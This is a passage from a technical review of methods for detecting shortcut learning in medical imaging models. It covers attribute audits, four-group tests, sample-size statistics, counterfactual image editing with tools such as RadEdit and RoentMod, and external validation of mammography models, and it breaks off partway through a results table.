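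To find out how much an attribute with a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a model's performance, the team stamped an artificial, perfectly visible mark on the images, varied how well the mark predicted malignancy, and trained a model on each version. They then tested each model on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities of the top three attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, because no real attribute can be read perfectly from an image, and its link to malignancy is unlikely to reverse completely in practice.

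The ranking doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate signs, so a clinician still has to judge attributes such as age. There is no universal threshold because the scores are not comparable between datasets. Utility measures one attribute at a time, so it will miss two attributes that predict the disease only in combination.

The list should also record whether anyone took a measurement. In an audit of 34,386 intensive-care records for models that predict death, Drenkow and colleagues found that many of the most detectable items were missing values, such as a temperature nobody had entered.

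Teams that use somebody else's encoder can audit its embeddings instead. *ShortKit-ML*, whose chest X-ray results appear in the previous section, bundles more than 20 detection methods for this. Its main safeguard is agreement between methods. On artificial embeddings, requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree removed all false alarms. But the same rule would have missed a weak planted signal (a shift of 0.2 standard deviations), which only five methods flagged.

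Even the corrected counts for real X-rays may be too high. They leave out the three methods that flag everything, but a fourth method, based on frequency, also raised a false alarm on every signal-free dataset once embeddings had 512 dimensions. RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768, and the frequency method was one of those that flagged most often on real X-rays. Linear probes, the simplest check, found sex but not race in the embeddings. *ShortKit-ML* takes this to mean that race is encoded in a more complicated way, though false alarms from the other methods could explain part of why their results differ from the probes'.

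### Screening features by training on them

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested which available features networks actually use, whereas a dataset audit only shows which ones they could use. It used MRI scans from more than 900 breast cancer patients, with over 100 recorded features covering the patient, the device and the imaging protocol. The networks had to distinguish image slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. The study excluded slices near the edge of a tumour.

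Won and colleagues first set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for testing. For each feature, they built training and validation sets in which it predicted the answer perfectly. In the ethnicity split, for example, all the tumour slices came from white patients and all the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. They divided these sets by patient, so no patient's slices appeared in both.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on the biased validation set and the unbiased test set. The first row is a random split with 400 training patients.

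| Feature tied to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT, validation | ViT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

Field strength and orientation stand out. The scanners operated at either 1.5 or 3 tesla, and Won and colleagues say the images can't be told apart by eye. The networks nevertheless classified the 1.5-tesla slices as showing tumours and the 3-tesla slices as tumour-free. In ten repetitions with different patients, accuracy was again close to 100% in validation and 50% in testing.

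The test set works well because each patient's scan includes slices with a tumour and slices without one, so a model can't use the scanner to predict the answer. In most diagnostic datasets, a patient either has the condition, such as pneumonia, or doesn't, so the tester has to balance scanners across the two groups.

Orientation records whether the researchers had flipped the image, so this feature was never in the hospital's data. For the ResNet-50 on the test set, the paper also reports scores of 0.04 and 1.00, which it labels as predictive values. In every row, however, the two scores average to the accuracy, as sensitivity and specificity do when the classes are equal in size. If that is what they are, the network found 4% of the tumour slices and correctly classified all the tumour-free ones. This is probably because every test image faced the same way, so the network gave nearly all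 of them the same answer. Quite different failures can produce the same 52% accuracy, so a tester should report results for each class separately.

The correlations in SpurBreast are perfect, which is rare in real data. The screening shows which features a network learns most readily, but not whether a model trained on ordinary data has learned them. It also can't test every feature. Won and colleagues could not build a split for nipple retraction because too few patients had it, and many other features had too many missing values.

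### Features nobody recorded

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin-lesion model that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin. The ISIC audit had no column for such marks or for rulers, so it could not have flagged either. At best, it can flag a recorded attribute that correlates with them. ICT&health describes skin images from two clinics, one of which saw more cancer, used a different camera and regularly put rulers in the picture. G-AUDIT will flag the clinic or the camera only if the records name it. Anyone who then compares the two clinics' images will soon see the rulers. SpurBreast's screening is also limited to recorded attributes, and *ShortKit-ML* needs a label for every attribute it looks for.

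Zhang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise contrast and sharpness. These detectors don't need a record, but someone has to suspect the feature first. They can also check generated images. When Zhang and colleagues compared 943 synthetic chest X-rays with 1,000 real ones, all supposedly normal, the contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05. It had separated the two sets almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed, even though the synthetic images looked convincing.

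It is less clear how far a score has to be from 0.5 to indicate a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues treat a significant departure from 0.50 as a sign of a shortcut, yet they call a Spanish collection clean when its contrast score was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). With thousands of images, tiny differences become statistically significant. A sensible tester would compare the score with the detector's result on clean data, which was 0.48 for this contrast detector.

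With a method published in November 2026, researchers can look for shortcuts without having a record of them or naming a suspect in advance. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break the output of the image encoder RAD-DINO into 12,288 separate features, most of them inactive for any given image. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that was given no drain labels, then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10 for how spurious it looked.

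Twenty-four features scored 8 or more when one version of the prompt asked about tubes and lines, and 38 did when the other asked only for cues that are not evidence of pneumothorax. The second list contained chest drains, heart monitor leads, text burned into the image and the black strip at the image's border, a feature nobody would have recorded as a column in the dataset.

The method can still miss things. It looks at about 1% of the features, so a cue that RAD-DINO represents weakly, or that separates the classes only slightly, will not reach the language model. And the language model has to be able to name what it sees. A difference such as 1.5 versus 3 tesla, which people can't see, could easily pass as harmless texture. Fel and colleagues also tried it on the best-known shortcut in chest radiography. To measure whether it had worked, they still needed test patients whose drain status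 was known. (There are also ways to find groups of failures without any recorded feature, which a later section covers.)

### The four-group test

A yes-or-no suspect feature and a yes-or-no diagnosis divide patients into four test groups. If the feature is a chest drain and the diagnosis is pneumothorax, the presence or absence of a drain suggests the right answer for patients who have both or neither, and the wrong answer for patients who have only one. The tester puts equal numbers of real patients in each group, so that the feature has no predictive value in the test set, and reports accuracy for each group.

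Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four figures. In the invented drain example it is 0%, although overall accuracy is 94%. A low value doesn't prove a shortcut, however. A model with a badly chosen threshold may miss half of all pneumothoraces, drained or not. The useful comparison is between groups with the same diagnosis:

- sensitivity with the drain minus sensitivity without it
- specificity without the drain minus specificity with it

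If the model relies on the drain, both differences should be positive. Each group contains only one diagnosis, so a tester can't calculate an AUC within a single group. A tester can calculate one AUC among drained patients and another among undrained patients, but the drain can't mislead the model when it is the same for every patient compared. Comparing undrained patients who have a pneumothorax with drained patients who don't would reveal the reliance on the drain, and the invented model would have an AUC of 0 on this comparison.

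Grouping images can be hard when a dataset doesn't label the suspect feature. CheXpert, for example, has no labels for chest drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) added non-expert drain labels for a subset of CheXpert's pneumothorax images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) then trained a classifier on such labels to find drains in the rest, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit errors, the paper kept only images that scored in roughly the top or bottom tenth, which probably means discarding about four fifths of them. That is a reasonable compromise, but the remaining drains are likely to be the obvious ones, so this test wouldn't show whether a model relies less on thin or half-hidden drains.

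The same paper kept one image per patient and, where there was a choice, preferred images from the groups in which the drain is misleading. Keeping one image per patient also prevents the same chest from appearing in several test groups. Someone treated for a pneumothorax may have an X-ray from before the drain, one with it and one from after its removal, each belonging to a different group. If any of these images is in the training data, the others shouldn't be in the test set.

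Balancing a test set on one feature can unbalance it on another. Patients with drains may be older and sicker, and more of their images may come from portable machines. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that test subsets built around one feature should not differ unexpectedly in others. For example, the mix of scanners should be the same for young and old patients, although the mix of diagnoses may legitimately differ.

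The usual remedy is to match each undrained pneumothorax with a drained one of similar size, in a patient of similar age, imaged on the same type of machine. In collections such as SIIM-ACR, where the pneumothorax has been outlined, the tester can measure its size from the outline. It is worth then recalculating the utility of every recorded item within the finished test set, because any item that still predicts the diagnosis could also explain the result.

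### How many patients are enough

The groups that matter most are usually the smallest. The invented test set had 1,000 radiographs but only 10 patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. A balanced test would therefore have 10 patients per group, and matching would reduce that further. At the same rate, finding 100 such patients would take 10,000 radiographs. The next section covers generated and edited cases, which can make up the shortfall.

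For an observed accuracy p in n cases, the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible true values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When p is 50%, this simplifies to 0.5 ± z / (2√(n + z²)).

| Cases in the group | 95% interval at 50% observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 16 | 28% to 72% |
| 25 | 32% to 68% |
| 628 | 46% to 54% |

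A model that scores 50% on 16 cases could have a true accuracy in that group of anywhere from just over a quarter to nearly three quarters. A model at the low end is dangerous, while one at the high end might be worth training further.

The Wald interval, the simpler textbook method, is a poor choice for small groups. If a model gets all 16 cases right, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 81% to 100%. In simulations of gaps between two models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and 95.6% with 200. The standard interval method for AUCs is also unreliable in small groups, so *meval* (2025), a free toolbox for comparing subgroups, switches to a different one for groups of 50 or fewer and lets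 users set a minimum group size.

The test by Fel and colleagues, which had 25 patients in each group, shows how much group size matters. A model trained on X-rays in which the drain predicted pneumothorax perfectly had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, against 56.0% for the same type of model trained on balanced data. With 25 patients, the Wilson intervals are 18% to 53% and 37% to 73%. Both accuracies are averages over three training runs, but extra runs don't add patients. The intervals overlap, though the difference is in the expected direction and a patient-by-patient comparison would be more sensitive. Some corrected models also scored higher than the balanced one, but the test is too small to show that they are better.

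Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate a model, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. If a model is truly 75% accurate in each of four groups, and each group has 25 patients, its worst-group accuracy will be about 66% on average. Testers should compare a model's worst-group accuracy with that of a control model on the same patients, since many sound models would miss a fixed target such as 75%.

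The number of patients needed depends on the size of the gap between the groups. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 97 patients in each group. Precise estimates require more. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that a 95% confidence interval 0.05 wide typically requires about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy, and more for the AUC.

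Testing many features further increases the number of patients needed. If 100 harmless features are each tested at a 5% threshold, about five will appear significant by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the number of patients needed per group rises from 97 to about 165. Fewer patients are needed if suspect features are first ranked on the training data and only the top few are tested, using patients not used for the ranking.

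Images from one patient are not independent cases. SpurBreast's test set has 6,788 slices, about 45 per patient. If a model's errors on slices from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would carry about as much information as 300 independent slices. Evaluators should calculate the confidence interval by resampling patients, not slices.

### Harder cases, wrong labels and prevalence

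A model can perform better on one group of patients than on another without using a shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them. Some or all of that gap may exist because the cases without drains are harder to diagnose.

The four groups help show whether the model relies on the drain or undrained cases are just harder to detect. Small, subtle pneumothoraces lower sensitivity in undrained patients, but they don't explain false alarms in drained patients who have no pneumothorax. Suppose sensitivity falls from 92% with a drain to 70% without one. If specificity is 90% in both cases, difficulty is the likelier cause. If specificity drops from 90% without a drain to 68% with one, the model is more likely to be relying on the drain. This isn't conclusive, because drained patients tend to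 be sicker and their X-rays more cluttered, which could also cause false alarms.

The next check is to match patients on severity, but comparing against a control model is better. The balanced model in the study by Fel and colleagues had no drain correlation to learn from, yet its accuracy in its worst group was only 56.0%. Most of the gap between 33.3% and a perfect score must therefore have some other cause, such as hard cases, label errors or a weak model. A tester who reported only the 33.3% would have wrongly attributed the whole gap to the drain.

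Wrong labels have two opposite effects. If a share e of the diagnoses in a group is wrong, a model with a true accuracy of a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fifth of the diagnostic labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 74% of the time. When those errors are concentrated in one group, the drop in accuracy looks like the effect of a shortcut. Errors in labelling the suspect feature hide a shortcut instead. If a fifth of the pneumothoraces labelled as undrained do have a drain, the hypothetical model that detects only drains scores 20% in that group instead of 0%.

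To check for both, experts should re-read a random sample from every group without seeing the model's answers. Re-reading only the cases the model got wrong is quicker, but it can only raise the model's score.

Prevalence is the easiest of the three to rule out. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% everywhere. Its accuracy is 80% in a group where half the patients are ill and 72% in a group where a tenth are. Someone comparing accuracy between two scanners could mistake this eight-point difference for a scanner shortcut, even though it comes only from which patients were sent to each scanner. Comparing sensitivity and specificity at one fixed threshold removes this effect. The four-group design also removes it, because each group contains a single diagnosis.

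For the same reason, the average over four equal groups doesn't predict accuracy in a clinic. To estimate clinic accuracy, the tester has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the clinic's patients. For the invented model, this brings the average from 50% back up to 94%, so both figures belong in the report, along with the group sizes.

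## Editing images to create cases the data lack

The test set of CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest X-rays, has only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. But the collection has hundreds of images with both. If a tester can erase the pneumothorax from one of these and leave the drain, the result is another example of the rare case.

A counterfactual image is an edited or generated version of a patient's image in which one chosen feature differs. Editing removes much of the work of matching cases, because the patient and the machine are the same in both images. But it may also change something else in the image or leave a trace of its own, and a model that reacts to either will look as if it relied on the chosen feature, such as a chest drain.

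### Erasing a pneumothorax and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a team mostly from Microsoft made these edits with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays from three public collections. Each X-ray was paired with a report summary or a list of findings, so that a written prompt can guide what the network generates. An edit takes five steps.

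1. The program makes a series of ever noisier copies of the original X-ray, until almost nothing of it is left. For each pair of neighbouring copies, it records the noise that would take the network from the noisier one back to the cleaner one. Replaying these records reproduces the original.
2. Starting from the noisiest copy, the network removes the noise again, this time under the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest X-ray.
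3. An "edit" mask, which follows an annotator's outline of the pneumothorax, limits where the prompt has any effect.
4. A "keep" mask covers the drain. After every denoising step, the program copies the original's version of that region back in.
5. A separate model scores the finished edit, and the program discards it if the score is too low.

In the third step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u). The program combines the two estimates:

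ε = ε_u + w × m × (ε_c − ε_u)

Here m is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside it, and w sets how strongly the prompt influences the edit. Pérez-García and colleagues used w = 15, which is high enough to remove the disease completely in most cases. Outside the mask, only ε_u remains. The network can still adjust this area, so the edit blends in without a visible border.

The score in the last step comes from BioViL-T, a model that converts X-rays and radiology text into comparable embeddings. It is the cosine of the angle between the change in the image's embedding and the change in the text's embedding when "Pneumothorax" becomes "No acute cardiopulmonary process". A score of 1 means that both embeddings moved in the same direction. The team discarded edited X-rays that scored below 0.2 and kept 628 with a drain and no pneumothorax.

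The keep mask matters because the generator is trained on the same kind of data as the models under test, in which drains and pneumothoraces usually occur together. When the team edited with LANCE, which uses no masks, removing the pneumothorax therefore sometimes removed the drain too. DiffEdit generates its own edit masks, but these overlapped poorly with the annotators' outlines (scoring 18, where 100 is a perfect match) and often included the drain. RadEdit therefore needs outlines of both the disease and the suspect feature, and few collections have both.

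### What the control models rule out

Pérez-García and colleagues tested two shortcuts. For COVID-19, they rebuilt the flawed design that DeGrave and colleagues had exposed, taking positive X-rays from a Spanish collection and negative ones from a Boston hospital. They erased the signs of disease from the Spanish images and left everything else unchanged, including the side markers. For pneumothorax, they trained a model on CANDID-PTX and tested it on the 628 edited images.

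Each experiment also had a control model, trained so that the shortcut would help it less. The COVID-19 control was trained on positives and negatives both from the Spanish collection. The pneumothorax control was trained on a different collection, SIIM-ACR, to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. The table gives mean accuracy over five training runs.

| Task | Model | Ordinary test set | Edited images |
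|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Control | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Control | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The control models in the second and fourth rows classified most of the same edited images correctly. So the falls to 5.5% and 17.9% can't be explained by the editor failing to remove the disease, or by it leaving smudges that any network would take for disease. If a third of the edits had left a visible pneumothorax, for instance, a control that detects pneumothorax well could hardly have scored 82%.

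The COVID-19 experiment used 2,774 edited images for testing, but the test split contained only 384 Spanish positives. Unless the team edited each image several times, most of the originals came from the training or validation data, and a network that had memorised those images might repeat the old label. However, the control model trained on the same Spanish positives, so it could have memorised them too, and it still scored 76.0%. The generator had also learned from the Boston hospital's images, so any of their style that leaked into the edits should have pushed the biased model towards the right answer.

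The pneumothorax control still lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues think it also relies mildly on drains. Some of the loss may arise because the ordinary test set mixes sick and healthy patients, whereas every edited image is free of the disease, so accuracy on the edited images is specificity. The control also differs from the biased model in its architecture, training data and extra outlining task, so the 64-point gap between them on the edited images doesn't measure the effect of the drain alone.

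The 16 real images can still be used to check the edited ones. A model that is right for 18% of such patients would get at least 8 of the 16 right only about once in 300 tries. If the model did get that many right, the editing would be the more likely cause of its low accuracy on the edited images.

The edited images also fill only one of the four test groups. Testers still need images of undrained pneumothoraces, but they can usually find real ones.

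### Adding a disease and watching the other predictions

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, adding a disease named in a prompt to an X-ray with no reported findings. Cooke and colleagues built it by loading the weights of RoentGen, a generator of chest X-rays, into a general image-editing program. It needed no further training or masks, and it takes under two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. This makes it far easier to use at scale than RadEdit, but without masks, nothing prevents it from changing other parts of the image.

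Cooke and colleagues had a radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist examine 800 edits, made from 100 X-rays and eight prompts, without seeing the prompts. The readers found 93% of the edits realistic. For six diseases, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. They saw it less often for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the team dropped both from the later experiments.

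They then gave the original and edited X-rays to four publicly available models, two of them large foundation models trained on several collections. For each disease, they ranked a model's output as a percentile of its outputs for the whole cohort and measured the median change. Adding one disease raised the predictions for the others in all four models. The foundation model Ark+ was the least affected, yet adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, predictions for pneumonia and for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points.

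A jump in percentile doesn't always produce a wrong diagnosis. Hernia, one of the six diseases, appears in 0.3% of the NIH X-rays the team used, so a sensible threshold for it would lie near the top of the ranking. A rise from the 20th percentile to the 78th would not change a hernia diagnosis. Testers should report how many outputs cross the threshold as well as how far they move.

### Shortcut, sound medicine or unwanted edit

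Cooke and colleagues interpret the rises as likely shortcuts. Some surely are, but their own reader study gives reasons for doubt. When the prompt asked for oedema, readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the edits, and they saw one in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other diseases. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in those images is correct, because the editing enlarged the heart. Interpreting a rise in that prediction therefore requires first excluding those edits.

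Other rises make medical sense. Oedema often results from heart failure, so an enlarged heart is a fair reason to suspect it, and pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer. Whether a model should use these links depends on what its users expect its output to mean. A lung mass should somewhat raise an estimate of the patient's overall chance of pneumonia, but it should not affect a score meant to report whether pneumonia is visible.

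The strongest candidates for a shortcut are pairs of medically unrelated diseases in which readers confirm that the second disease is absent. If adding oedema to an X-ray raises the model's prediction for hernia and no hernia is visible, the increase is an error. The model may have learned that every label is more common on sick-looking X-rays. But Cooke and colleagues compared edited images with untouched originals, so the model may instead be responding to traces of the editing. They acknowledge that the edits may contain subtle changes that human readers can't see.

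Such traces are common in generated images. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, trained a simple classifier to recognise artificial chest X-rays. It flagged 4,677 of 5,000 images from a generator absent from its training data, and only 110 of 2,297 real X-rays from the NIH. The artificial X-rays were wholly generated, and an edit that starts from a real X-ray may leave fainter traces. To separate the two explanations, a tester can run the editor with a prompt for a normal chest and see whether the predictions still rise.

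Cooke and colleagues also retrained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Most of the unwanted rises disappeared, and on NIH images its AUCs were 0.03 to 0.19 higher than those of an existing model trained on the same collection. But the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, which the team attributes to each edit having added only one disease. A test set built from the same kind of edits would make this error look like high specificity, so it should also include real patients who have two of the diseases together.

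### Brightness, contrast and blur

The simplest edits, such as darkening every pixel, stretching the contrast, blurring the image or adding noise, need no generative model. The tester applies them and measures how much accuracy falls. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies seven kinds of damage at five strengths each. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), the brightness test multiplies each pixel of a chest X-ray by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 or 2.2, and the contrast test multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by factors between 0.2 and 2.5.

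These tests need few resources, and anyone can repeat them exactly. They are a reasonable way to check whether a badly exposed X-ray will confuse a model. Choosing the strength of the change is difficult because a weak change may not affect any model, and a strong one can destroy the evidence. For example, if a program multiplies brightness by 2.2 and caps the result at white, everything above about 45% of full brightness turns white, and a faint lung edge in that range disappears. An expert couldn't find the edge either, so a wrong answer is no longer a sign of a shortcut.

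Passing a test that alters brightness or blur may also mean little, because developers often vary both at random during training to make a model more robust. And a real change of scanner affects many image properties at once, which adjusting a single setting doesn't reproduce.

### Changing the scanner or the recorded sex

Stammel and colleagues compared these simple changes with a generator based on a causal model, which specifies what influences what. In their model for chest X-rays, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect how the image looks. The generator takes an X-ray and its known scanner and infers everything else about the picture, a set of numbers u that should capture the patient's anatomy. It then redraws the image with the same u and a different scanner:

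u = f⁻¹(image, scanner A)

new image = f(u, scanner B)

To test whether a model's results on edited images predict its results on real ones, the team trained pneumonia models on PadChest images from one manufacturer's scanners, Philips or IDC. They then tested each model on edited images that imitated the other manufacturer and on real images from it. The real images had the same mix of pneumonia and age groups as the original test set. They scored the models by average precision, which summarises the trade-off between catching cases and raising false alarms. They repeated the experiment for recorded sex, and for scanners in mammography, where the task was to grade breast density rather than find cancer.

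The correlations below compare the change in score on edited images with the change on real ones.

| What changed | Edited images | Best simple change | Edits got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and recorded sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower (no figure given) | 96% |

Models trained on Philips images did better on real IDC images than on Philips ones. The edited images reproduced this improvement, but the simple changes did not. Models trained on IDC images did worse on Philips ones, and the edited images misestimated this drop by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple change.

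The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it pools 18 models, nine for each direction, and the real scores rose in one direction and fell in the other. A method that correctly predicted only whether scores would rise or fall would still produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.49. If the edits had separated the two directions perfectly and ranked the nine models within each at random, τ would have averaged 0.53. On this evidence, the edited images can show that a new scanner will cause trouble, but there is little sign that they can identify which of nine similar models will handle it best. The ranking results for recorded sex were more encouraging (τ = 0.70).

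In mammography, the edits underestimated the loss in model performance, most of all for the Senograph 2000D scanner. Their average error there was 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 from simply changing the gamma, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones.

A larger limitation is that the generator had trained on images from the target scanner, though not on images of the test patients or on any pneumonia labels. The method therefore can't test a model against a scanner from which nobody has images yet. It does spare the tester from collecting diagnosed cases, which helps when the disease is rare. For a common disease, having experts label a few hundred of the target scanner's images may be easier and more convincing.

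The causal model may also be wrong, because it leaves out pneumonia. In the test data, 6.1% of the patients examined on one manufacturer's scanners had pneumonia, compared with 2.0% on the other's. A generator trained on such data could learn to associate the first manufacturer's scanners with pneumonia, and add some signs of the disease when it makes an image look as if it came from one of them. Stammel and colleagues similarly warn that editing recorded sex may also change anatomy or positioning that is only correlated with it. They leave radiologists' review of the images to future work.

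### Checks for an edited test set

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposed three checks that researchers still use. Editing an image with no change specified should return the original, undoing an edit should restore the original, and the intended change should appear. A tester needs all three because a model that always returned the original image would pass the first two perfectly, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out.

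The no-change edit can reveal that a generator works poorly on a given set of images. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, took a generator trained on one hospital's X-rays and adapted it to NIH images. When they adapted only the part that makes the edits, the generator distorted the area around the lungs even when asked for no change. When they also adapted the part that compresses and redraws the image, the distortion fell from 0.092 to 0.015 on a standard measure of visible difference. Giving the no-change images to the model under test is also useful, because any shift in its answers is a reaction to the generator's distortions.

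Classifiers can be used to check whether an edit made the intended change, but their results vary. Xing and colleagues used their generator to add or remove pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and scored the same edited images with six classifiers. The measured success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. The six largely agreed on which editing method was best, so such scores can be used to rank methods. But a success rate from a single classifier means little, and radiologists should check at least a sample of the edited images.

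Testers must also check for unintended changes. If an edit alters a patient's apparent age or race, a model that uses either as a shortcut would react to that change, and the tester would wrongly attribute the reaction to the disease or the drain. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier editing models made such changes when adding oedema. On real X-rays, a race classifier had an AUC of 0.996, and the ages predicted by a second network had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ages. After editing with RadEdit, these figures fell to 0.80 and 0.48. Min and colleagues' own model, which confines changes to the relevant region, kept them at 0.98 and 0.83. The comparison puts RadEdit at some disadvantage, because it had to use a standard mask for each disease instead of one fitted to the patient.

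One cause of these side effects is the guidance weight, the w in RadEdit's formula. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied generators that receive a list of attributes, such as disease, sex and race. When a single weight applies to the whole list, raising it to make the disease more visible also exaggerates every other attribute. They instead give each group of attributes its own weight, so that only the intended change gets stronger.

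Realism ratings need real images for comparison. Cooke and colleagues showed their readers only edited X-rays, so nobody knows how many real ones the same readers would have found realistic. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which was which, and often gave both kinds middling scores. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists took some real X-rays for synthetic because the images showed catheters, pacemakers or clips. Readers may also doubt a realistic edit that shows a chest drain.

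The most convincing check is to plant a shortcut of known strength and see whether editing the test images reveals it. Xing and colleagues trained models to recognise pleural effusion at ten levels of correlation with the X-ray view (whether the beam passed through the chest front to back or back to front). At the strongest level, 81.0% of back-to-front training images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images. The team then edited each test image to switch its view. The share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. Randomly flipping, shifting or recolouring the images produced no such rise. On real images with the same bias, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels.

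Even at the weakest level, 11% of the diagnoses changed, partly because some correlation remained in the data and perhaps partly because the edits were imperfect. An 11% rate in a new model is therefore not unusual, and testers should compare the model's rate with that of a control model rather than with zero.

If developers have used edited images to train a model, the test edits should come from a different generator. Otherwise the model may pass because it has learned the first generator's artifacts. Xing and colleagues used separate generators when they added view-switched images to the training data. At the strongest level of bias, the share of changed diagnoses fell from 59.3% to 11.5%. But the two generators were versions of the same method, so they may have shared some artifacts.

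## Testing on other hospitals and on unfamiliar inputs

An edited image differs from the original only in ways that somebody chose or a generator learned, whereas images from another hospital can also differ in ways nobody thought of. "Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing" can mean testing whether a model diagnoses correctly on data from elsewhere, or testing OOD detection, which is recognising inputs that the model should not judge at all. These two tasks can conflict, because a detector that rejects every image from a new scanner prevents correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

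### Choosing the outside data

In external validation, testers run a finished model on patients from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. The sick and the healthy patients should come from the same hospitals, or the test will repeat the flaw that DeGrave and colleagues found in the COVID-19 collections. The images should also come from the kinds of machine that doctors will use with the model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels. It warns hospitals that a product's training images are likely to be older than their equipment. The audit took these settings from file headers and ran no AI model, so it can't show how much the differences matter.

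The definition of a correct answer also has to be the same at each hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The model's sensitivity was 54.1% when every cancer found within 39 months was counted, and 91.3% when only cancers found at that screening were counted. A developer who counted only cancers found at screening in their own hospital, but counted all cancers found within 39 months elsewhere, would see sensitivity fall by about 37 percentage points even if the model performed equally well in both places.

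### Setting the threshold beforehand

Testers should fix the decision threshold before they see the external test results. Choosing it afterwards, on the same patients, hides errors that a hospital would see as soon as it started using the model.

Kelly and colleagues saw such errors when they ran the model at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold on data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the model would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The model still ranked the images well, with an AUC per breast of 0.98, the same as in the earlier data, but the threshold was too lenient. After about two weeks the team made it stricter, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC alone would not have revealed the problem, and a tester who saw only the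 recall rate might have suspected a shortcut.

A single threshold can also work on one device and fail on another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They first chose one threshold for all three devices, then a separate one for each.

| Device | Cancers | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
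|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
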